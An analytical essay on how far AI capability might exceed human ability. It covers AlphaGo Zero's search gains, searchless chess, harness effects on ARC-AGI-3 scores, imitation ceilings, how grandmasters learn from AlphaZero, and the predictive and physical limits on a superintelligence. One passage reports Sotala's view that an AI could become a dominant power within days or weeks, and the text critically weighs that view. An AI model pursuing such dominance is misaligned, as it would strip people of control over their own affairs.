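Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared the finished program with its own network. The network alone, which simply played its most probable move, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. The difference of 2,130 points means expected odds of

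10^(2,130/400) ≈ 211,000 to 1.

No match could be long enough to confirm these odds directly, so they rely on results against programs of intermediate strength.

The search procedure counts as design, because programmers wrote it and training left it unchanged. Some of its benefit comes from scale, since a faster computer runs more simulations in five seconds. The program's 5,185 Elo points can't be divided into 2,130 from design and 3,055 from learning, because Elo ratings have no true zero and search is weak without a good network. Earlier Go programs with similar search reached only strong amateur level, even with a lot of handwritten Go knowledge, so adding the network to the search also brings an enormous gain. Some of the network's skill came from copying the search during training, so its 3,055 points partly reflect design too.

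AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version rated 3,739 on the same scale, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Odds of four to one correspond to a gap of 241 points, which would put Lee Sedol at about 3,500, above AlphaGo Zero's network alone and far below the network with search. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five games, and the match allowed much more time per move than the games used for the ratings. Professionals also read ahead, so a fairer opponent for the network alone would be a professional who had to play the first move that came to mind.

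Silver and colleagues also compared different networks and different kinds of training. The table converts the differences into odds.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Lead in Elo points | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search added | The trained network | 2,130 | 211,000 to 1 |
| Residual layers instead of plain ones | Training games and search method | Over 600 | Over 32 to 1 |
| One network for moves and evaluation instead of two | Training games and search method | About 600 | About 32 to 1 |
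| Self-play from scratch instead of a start from human games | Type of network, learning algorithm and main search method | 327 | 6.6 to 1 |

Residual layers have connections that carry a signal past part of the network, which makes deep networks easier to train. Together, the two changes to the network added about 1,200 points, or odds of 1,000 to 1, with the same games to learn from. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a better design can learn far more from the same experience. The residual design also came from image recognition, so it was useful beyond one field. Hanson thinks such insights are rare, and one example doesn't show that they are common.

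The last row compares AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master, which first learned from human games. This is a less clean test, because Master also used handwritten features of the game. But the size of the lead is fairly reliable, because Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, close to the 87 per cent score that the Elo formula predicts.

### Search that becomes a learned skill

Chess researchers have since tried to store the results of search in a network's weights. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games. Computing these estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play a game, the network rates each legal move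 once and picks the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2,299 and its teacher, Stockfish, 2,711. That 412-point gap implies odds of about 11 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. The network also relied on a separate rule that consulted Stockfish when several moves all seemed certain to win. Without this rule, it sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game.

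The result makes it harder to classify a skill by its source. Stockfish finds good moves through search, which people mostly designed. The network learned to play similar moves, but people can't learn them the same way because its training used 15 billion estimates.

Larger networks did better, but the gains became smaller. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size again added 40. If each further doubling also added 40 points, the network would need about ten more doublings, to some 280 billion parameters, to match its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether more scale would be enough, and suggest that closing the gap might take a better architecture. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes an architecture adapted to chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, versions of similar size play better than their network with less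 computing.

Search still helps networks that learned through self-play. In the same tournament, it added 478 points to AlphaZero, the chess successor to AlphaGo Zero, and 440 to the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, over their evaluation networks alone. These gains are far smaller than the one in Go, but the chess programs ran only 400 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero could run about 20,000 in five seconds at the speed of its training games.

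The strongest chess program, Stockfish, still relies on search, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026, a rating list for computer programs had Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444.

### The same weights with a different memory

In a newer case, involving language models, the weights stayed the same while the software around them changed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs each model through a harness, a program that shows the model the game's state and carries out the model's chosen actions.

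ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 model under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories. The table gives the scores at each reasoning effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
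|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, better memory management added 36 percentage points. Memory management mattered more than effort, since the model scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

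The extra memory is a design difference, but how well it works depends on training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The harness that ARC Prize used at the time discarded this reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

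One could therefore say that the Provider Adapter gives a model more ability, or that the Standard harness prevents it from using the ability it has. A physician who forgot her reasoning after every question to a patient would also do badly, even with her medical knowledge intact. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

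A change of harness can also make progress between models look larger than it was. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The rest of the increase came from the other harness's different memory. Astra's gain under the Standard harness could come from a better architecture, more training or both, and these scores don't show which.

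In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. DeepMind's programmers had to supply AlphaGo Zero with its search procedure, whereas Astra wrote search programs for games it had never seen. Astra used its learned programming skill to produce what we would call design if a person had written it.

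### Whether imitation stops at the human level

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so one might expect them to become no more capable than the people they imitate. Silver and colleagues give a similar reason for not training on human games: expert data may cap performance.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games played on Lichess by players below a certain rating. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, without the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings.

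The outcome depended on the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its moves. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for the players. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. The first model's lead of about 450 points over the best players in its training data corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in its favor.

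The improvement works like a majority vote. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the right move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among six mistakes. Each mistake then has a probability of only 10 per cent, so a model at low temperature always plays the right move. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a small number of positions, probably those where weak players often blunder.

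At temperature 1 the model would only reproduce the average of the players, and an average can't exceed the best of them. A vote also fails if most players make the same mistake. This may be why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass them. These players' moves were less varied, so their remaining mistakes were probably more alike.

A model can also combine experts with different strengths. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert is good at different kinds of problem and guesses randomly on the others, a model trained on all of them can outperform every one. A language model that learns from doctors, lawyers and chemists may similarly match the best specialist in each field, making it more capable overall than any individual. But Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

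Another argument against the ceiling is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A person can multiply two primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a chemist who reports an experiment copies the result from her instruments, but a model that predicts the report has to infer the result from the chemistry it has learned. Training therefore favours knowledge that the chemist didn't need in order to write the report.

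This shows what a perfect predictor could do. Real training may stop well short of that, as in searchless chess, where the network had to predict in one step what Stockfish had worked out through search. Predicting people is also different from outperforming them. Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's type on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. Yet the self-taught AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first day of training. A model that can identify the best move will still predict a blunder if the player seems likely to make one, so developers need some other way to bring out its full ability.

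Reinforcement learning is one way for a program to surpass people, because it rewards success instead of resemblance to them. In Go, it was enough by itself. AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and then beat it 100 games to none. It rediscovered much of what people had learned about Go over thousands of years, and came to prefer some corner sequences that nobody had known.

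Current language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and some of their results exceed what people had achieved. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. These results are strong evidence against a fixed ceiling at the level of the people who wrote the training text, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Both tasks also have a clear standard of success, and imitation may limit a model much more on tasks without one.

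### How much people can learn from the programs

If part of a program's lead is learned, people should be able to reduce the gap by studying what it knows. They would have to learn from a teacher or a set of good examples, because repeating the program's training would take too long. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, and someone who played ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years to play that many.

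In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such a shortcut in AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a pattern across many units that appears when the program pursues a certain kind of plan. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Then they found chess positions where each concept mattered.

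Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2,700 and 2,800 and one slightly lower. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Each player was tested on three or four concepts, with four positions per concept at each stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

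| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** |

Before the lesson, the players missed AlphaZero's move in 39 of 52 positions. Afterwards they missed it in 28, so about 28 per cent of the gap on this test had closed. That is a lot for so few examples, but the estimate is very uncertain. The fourth player improved by a single position. No control group solved both sets without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier.

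The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that seemed teachable. They didn't measure whether the players won more games afterward.

The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new positions but decided against it. In one position, AlphaZero advanced a pawn instead of recovering lost material, and the player rejected the move because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as harmless. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on general rules, such as getting the king to safety early, while AlphaZero is less bound by them. A player may therefore understand a new idea without knowing when to trust it. Deciding that often requires calculating what follows, and AlphaZero's search gives it an advantage there that players can't gain by studying examples.

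Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, it used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available.

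Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from any earlier one in the data. Before the programs arrived, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they scored 0.09 points lower. New moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so players became much better at choosing when and how to try something new.

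The players may simply have memorised the program's moves, but three tests suggest that memorisation was not the whole explanation. Quality also rose among the 60 per cent of human moves that differed from the program's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games had left known sequences by move 21. It also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would be of little use.

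The timing makes the programs a likely cause, since no comparable jump had occurred in the previous decades. But we can't tell what share of the gap the 0.6-point improvement closed without knowing how far professional moves were from the program's at the start. The programs also kept improving. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol the year before. Professionals would have had to improve by as much in that time to stop the gap from widening.

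In chess, people have had far longer to learn. Almost thirty years after Deep Blue's victory, Stockfish is still rated some 770 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Grandmasters routinely prepare with such programs, but studying the programs' moves and analysis has not closed the gap, partly because the programs search through possible moves and partly because a list of good moves doesn't contain everything a network uses to find them. A lead that a program learned from experience can therefore still be mostly unavailable to people.

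### From games to open-ended work

Search is unusually well suited to board games. AlphaGo Zero has the exact rules of Go, so it knows what position each move will produce and can try bad moves in simulation without consequence. Doctors have no equally exact model of a patient. A program that searched thousands of possible treatments using an inaccurate model might pick one that looked good only because the model was wrong about it. The 2,130 points that search added in Go are therefore a poor guide to how much it would add in medicine.

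Self-play is also hard to transfer to work without quick, clear feedback. A game of Go ends with a winner, and the program can start another at once. Someone who designs a school curriculum may wait years for results and then disagree with colleagues about whether they are good. Mathematics and programming are closer to games because a computer can check many of the answers. Superhuman results in these fields are better evidence about AI research than results in Go, but they don't show how well a program chooses which problem to solve.

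ARC-AGI-3 tests more of this than Go does, since the player has to discover the goal. Even so, ARC Prize does not consider Astra's near-perfect score proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a narrow format, while people's ordinary work often lacks all three.

These differences could make the gap outside games smaller or larger. Design could matter less there, because search needs an accurate model of what will happen, which may not be available. But a gap that comes from learning could be harder for people to close. Anyone can replay a finished game and study the winner's moves, whereas a company's AI system might learn from millions of private conversations and software projects while outsiders see only its answers.

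Success at a game may not carry over to a more general system. Specialised programs have played chess better than any human for decades, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about the game. Yet *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning about chess in words.

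## Where tasks and the physical world limit a more intelligent system

An AI could become far better at reasoning than people and still achieve only slightly more than they do. On some tasks, people or existing programs already reach the best possible result. Other tasks depend on chance, on information nobody has, or on processes that take a fixed amount of time.

### Games with a best possible result

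In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that English draughts, or checkers, ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A program that follows their proof never loses, so even a superintelligence could at best draw against it.

The limit is less strict against people, because they make mistakes. In many positions several moves preserve the draw, and a clever player can choose the one most likely to lead a person into a mistake. A superintelligence could therefore beat people more often than a program that picks randomly among the drawing moves.

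Nobody has solved chess, but the best programs seem close enough to perfect play that they draw most games against one another from the normal starting position. Organisers of computer tournaments often use unbalanced openings to get more decisive results. Suppose a new program never loses to the old champion, but wins only two games in 100 and draws the rest. It scores 51 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of

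400 × log₁₀(0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 7 Elo points.

Extra strength in chess also makes little difference against people once the lead is large. Stockfish already has an expected score of about 98.8 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and another 400 rating points would raise it only to 99.9 per cent. Extra strength would matter again if Stockfish had to start without a knight, because it would no longer be so close to winning every game.

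Some ordinary work tasks also have an obvious limit on how well they can be done. If a clerk sorts a list of names correctly, a machine can't produce a better result. It can only do the job faster or more cheaply.

### How quickly forecasts fail

Many other tasks depend on prediction. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow roughly exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess. If errors double every T days, measurements that are k times as accurate extend a useful forecast by

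T × log₂ k days.

With a doubling time of a day and a half, measurements 1,000 times as accurate add

1.5 × 9.97 ≈ 15 days.

Making the measurements a further thousand times as accurate extends the weather forecast by only another 15 days. Extending it by a year would take 243 doublings of accuracy, a factor of about 10^73. The whole atmosphere contains only about 10^44 molecules.

A day and a half is a realistic figure for large weather systems. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days, matching the formula. They expected much less improvement for small events such as thunderstorms.

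More intelligence could improve the instruments and the weather model but could not stop the errors from growing. It could, however, reduce the need for long forecasts. A farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain on a particular day next summer can install irrigation, and a chess player wins by responding well to each move without planning the whole game.

### What a machine could add to human expertise

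Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, asks how much the limits of prediction would hold an AI back. He starts with research on how people become experts. According to this research, experts rely on mental representations, stored patterns they use to recognise what a situation means, what to expect and what to do. A firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire knows immediately how to fight it. In an unfamiliar situation, he may need to mentally simulate what would happen, such as how a harness would pull on the person he is trying to rescue.

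People develop good representations only if they get feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau listed professions whose experts perform well, including weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters, and others whose experts perform badly, including court judges, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst may work on a different problem each time and never find out.

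Feedback doesn't help if there are no stable patterns to learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think this is true of long-term political forecasting. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can work out how.

Sotala thinks AI could improve on experts partly by running larger simulations. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually include about three causes and six steps. In one of his cases, an economist used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how introducing markets would affect Poland's economy. His prediction was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. A machine with a larger working memory could include that reluctance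 and thousands of other factors, and correct the simulation whenever a prediction failed.

The Polish case also suggests that the gain could be small. If three factors are enough for a fairly accurate forecast, a thousand more may add little, and a machine that misjudged their effects could make a worse forecast.

The other possible improvement is in recognising patterns. By 2015, computer models could use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. Sotala expects a more sophisticated system to learn much more from the same data. Behaviour that looks unpredictable today may therefore contain patterns that people can't detect. Similarly, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory.

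An AI could also get much of its feedback from existing records. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then checking the move that was played. An AI could similarly test its understanding of people on millions of recorded conversations. Sotala accepts that other subjects, such as physics, would probably need new experiments.

He concludes that the limits of prediction are real but do little to cap AI's abilities in practice. He also suggests that a ceiling at the human level would be a coincidence, because the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals limit human intelligence whether or not more intelligence would be useful.

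Sotala also considers it plausible that an AI could become a dominant power within days or weeks, since he found no practical minimum for the time it would need. This conclusion is weaker, because the lack of a proven minimum doesn't make a very short time likely, and much of what an AI would need to do in the physical world takes longer.

### Room for improvement in forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think people are already close to the limit in some important areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that these tasks have a large irreducible error, which nobody can avoid because the outcome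 depends partly on chance.

Forecasting tournaments make it possible to examine this claim with numbers. They use the Brier score, which in one common version is 2(1 − p)² if an event happens and 2p² if it doesn't, where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. If the available evidence supports a probability of exactly 80 per cent, the best score a forecaster can expect is

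0.8 × 2(0.2)² + 0.2 × 2(0.8)² = 0.32.

No amount of intelligence can improve on this without further evidence.

Sotala reports results from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Greece would remain in the European Union until a given date. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 after the first year, while the other participants scored 0.37. The superforecasters improved to 0.07 by the end of the second year. They were also more accurate 300 days before an event than the others were 100 days before it.

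They did this largely by breaking questions into parts. One superforecaster had to predict whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after several years, then listed the people who might have put it there, including enemies who could have contaminated the body after his death. An AI could investigate many such possibilities at once. Teams did better than individuals with similar training, by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year.

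These results show that ordinary participants were far from the limit. In the weather example, extending a forecast from 5 days to 15 would take measurements about 100 times as accurate, whereas the superforecasters extended political forecasts threefold mainly by making better use of evidence that others could also have found.

But the superforecasters' Brier score was already 0.07, and the best possible score is 0, so nobody could do much better on the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that AI can't get far ahead of the best people on questions like these, although even a small improvement could be valuable to an investor or a government.

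A more intelligent system may have more room to improve on human forecasts when the questions are harder. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner report that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Nobody knows how much of this error is irreducible, because an event that people fail to predict may still be predictable. Weather forecasts have improved over time, which is a reason not to judge the limit by what people can do now.

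*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". Recent evidence supports this view for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. If so, the canvassers were far from the limit of what was possible in that setting.

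The donation result isn't a direct test of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against a person's interests. Many donors want to help and only need a good reason. It may be much harder to persuade someone to give their savings to a stranger, and AI's advantage there could be smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim also depends on the human baseline. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI's help. But someone who copies a better forecaster's probabilities will get the same score without adding anything. If an AI does equally well with and without a human partner, that shows only that the partner did no harm.

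### Limits that apply to any superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list several fundamental limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. The table leaves out the physical limits on computing. Its last column is not from their list and gives ways a capable system might partly get around each limit.

| Limit | What a superintelligence could not do | What it might do instead |
|---|---|---|
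| Real time | Speed up an experiment on an organism, an economy or a society that it can't simulate accurately | Choose more informative experiments and run many at once |
| Physical manipulation | Make every logically possible arrangement of matter, or build things instantly | Design things that are quicker to build |
| Observation and control | Know or control everything, since measurements have finite precision | Build better instruments, or make plans that work in many situations |
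| Complexity | Solve every case of some problems exactly in a practical time | Find good approximate answers |
| Logic | Settle every mathematical question, or determine for every program whether it will stop | Settle many particular cases |

Because of computational complexity, raw speed can help very little with some problems. If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each added item, a computer that is a million times as fast can handle only 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

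In practice, people rarely need the exact answer. Complexity stops a superintelligence from always finding the shortest delivery route, but if a company's route is already within 1 per cent of the shortest, even a perfect planner could save only about 1 per cent of the distance.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular achievement is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. For instance, no known law of physics rules out a cure for ageing, but this doesn't show that a safe treatment exists or how many experiments it would take to find one.

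They also discuss a possible limit of current methods, which Alexander Lerchner, one of the team, calls the "abstraction barrier". He suggests that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. As a thought experiment, they imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that such a model could work out general relativity.

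No scientist of that period could have done so either, because the necessary mathematics and measurements didn't exist. So the example is better evidence that discovery depends on accumulated knowledge than that machines have a special weakness. But even an AI that formed new concepts easily would have to test them, and the speed of chemical reactions and biological processes would limit how fast it could.

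### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a system would achieve if it were a little more intelligent and nothing else changed. These returns are low when something else is scarce, such as time, data or people's permission.

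Suppose a laboratory can run only 100 experiments a year. A system that proposes 10,000 good experiments instead of 1,000 helps only if its best 100 are better than the best 100 of the 1,000. Amodei expects such limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks a capable system will find ways around many of them over time.

Among people, greater ability seems to keep helping even at the top of the range. Sotala cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people in which the share who later earned patents kept rising with ability.

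| Group | Share with a patent |
|---|---|
| General population | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% |

Ability may not explain the whole difference, since the most talented people may also have had better schools or chosen more technical careers. Patents are a rough measure of achievement, too. Still, there is no sign in the figures that extra ability stops being useful near the top.

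Returns to research can fall across a field even while individual researchers benefit from greater ability. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. They point out that an operator could increase the number of AI systems doing research 20-fold within hours or weeks by giving them more computers, whereas people take years to train. This would end a shortage of researchers, but laboratories or data could still be in short supply.

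### How delays shrink an advantage

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model of how much intelligence speeds up research. An agent tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful. The chance that its next test is useful is therefore

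β + (1 − β)r.

If half of the hypotheses are useful, an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 has a 0.55 chance of choosing a useful one and a highly intelligent agent with β = 0.9 has a 0.95 chance, so the second agent makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. If one hypothesis in 20 is useful, the chances are 0.145 and 0.905, and the second agent is 6.2 times as fast. This ratio rises toward a limit of nine as useful hypotheses become rarer and random choices succeed less often.

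Luuk also simulated longer searches in which some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The table shows the average time, over 100 runs, that each agent needed to make all the progress it could. An ordinary test takes one unit of time if tests are fast and 100 if they are slow. In two of the simulations, ten important hypotheses need authorisation, which makes them take 20 times as long to test if tests are fast and five times as long if they are slow.

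| Simulation | Ordinary agent | Highly intelligent agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no added useless hypotheses, fast tests | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Few facts known, fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Few facts known, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Slow tests hardly change the ratio between the two agents' search times, because both agents wait equally long for each result. But they delay both agents so much that the highly intelligent agent with slow tests takes almost 11 times as long as the ordinary agent with fast ones. Authorisation shrinks the ratio because better choices can't avoid all of the delay. With fast tests, it adds 41 units to the highly intelligent agent's time, making its search almost five times as long, and 56 units to the ordinary agent's,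 making its search only 1.6 times as long.

The maximum ratio of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, both numbers that Luuk chose. If the weaker agent has a β of 0.009 instead, the maximum is 100, and the stronger agent was 55 times as fast in the simulation with slow tests and no authorisation. Nobody knows how often human scientists pick the best available experiment, so the model can show how delays shrink an advantage, but not how large AI's advantage over people could be.

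The model also assumes that intelligence never shortens a test, which Luuk calls its "strongest structural commitment". But a more intelligent system might invent an instrument that made every later test faster. It would still have to build the instrument and check that it worked, but could then gain far more than the model allows.

This model defines intelligence as making better choices and ignores the time spent thinking. In the model, an agent that thought 10,000 times as fast but chose no better would gain nothing. Real research takes some thinking time, so speed does help. If a drug takes five years to design and seven to test in patients, instant design would cut the total from 12 years to seven.

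Better choices about what to test could save much more time. Suppose a company tests ten drugs one after another, each in a seven-year trial, and only the tenth works. A researcher who chose that drug first would save nine trials, or 63 years. Faster hardware would help only if the extra thinking led to a better choice. A system that already knew why the first nine drugs fail wouldn't need to test them.

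### Whether the limits are near the human level

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that capabilities can plateau and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that this is no reason to expect AI to stop close to the human range, since human intelligence has many limitations too and people still reached the Moon. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea of strict "speed limits" to AI progress.

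This is convincing as a general claim, but at some tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses or predicting fair coin tosses, a superintelligence can do no better than a careful adult.

Some tasks leave little room to outperform people because people designed them for themselves. Examiners choose questions that good students can answer, so two candidates with full marks may differ enormously in ability. Nobody set the difficulty of treating diseases or improving materials to suit human ability, so there is much less reason to think that doctors are close to the best possible treatment for cancer, or engineers to the best possible battery.

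## Forecasts of how large the gap will become

Most AI forecasts estimate when AI will reach human level, not how large its lead will be afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also gives a date, and explicitly leaves out how quickly AI would improve once it surpassed human researchers.

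Expert surveys have the same limitation. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. A machine that was better at every task could do every job, so much of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a newer panel's median dates for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, as 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's definition of AGI does include a small lead, since the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

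Forecasts of when AI will reach human level don't determine how far it will later surpass humans. Two people who both expect human-level AI in 2030 could still disagree about whether AI in 2040 will be slightly better than the best scientists or so far ahead that those scientists can't contribute.

### A unit for the lead over the best humans

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the few forecasters to state a size. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the lead of a superintelligence over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's abilities are spread. If s is the number of standard deviations above the median, the condition is

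s_superintelligence − s_best = 2 × (s_best − s_median).

The median person has s = 0, so a superintelligence needs three times the s of the best human.

If 1,000 people train to read X-rays, their abilities follow a bell curve, and one in 1,000 reaches the level of the best, then the best is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligence would have to be three times as far above the median, at 9.27 standard deviations, a level that about one person in 10^20 would reach. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

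The threshold depends on how many people the best one is chosen from:

| Best human is the best of | Best human's s | Superintelligence's s | People who would reach that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 6.98 | 1 in 7 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 9.27 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 14.26 | 1 in 5 × 10^45 |

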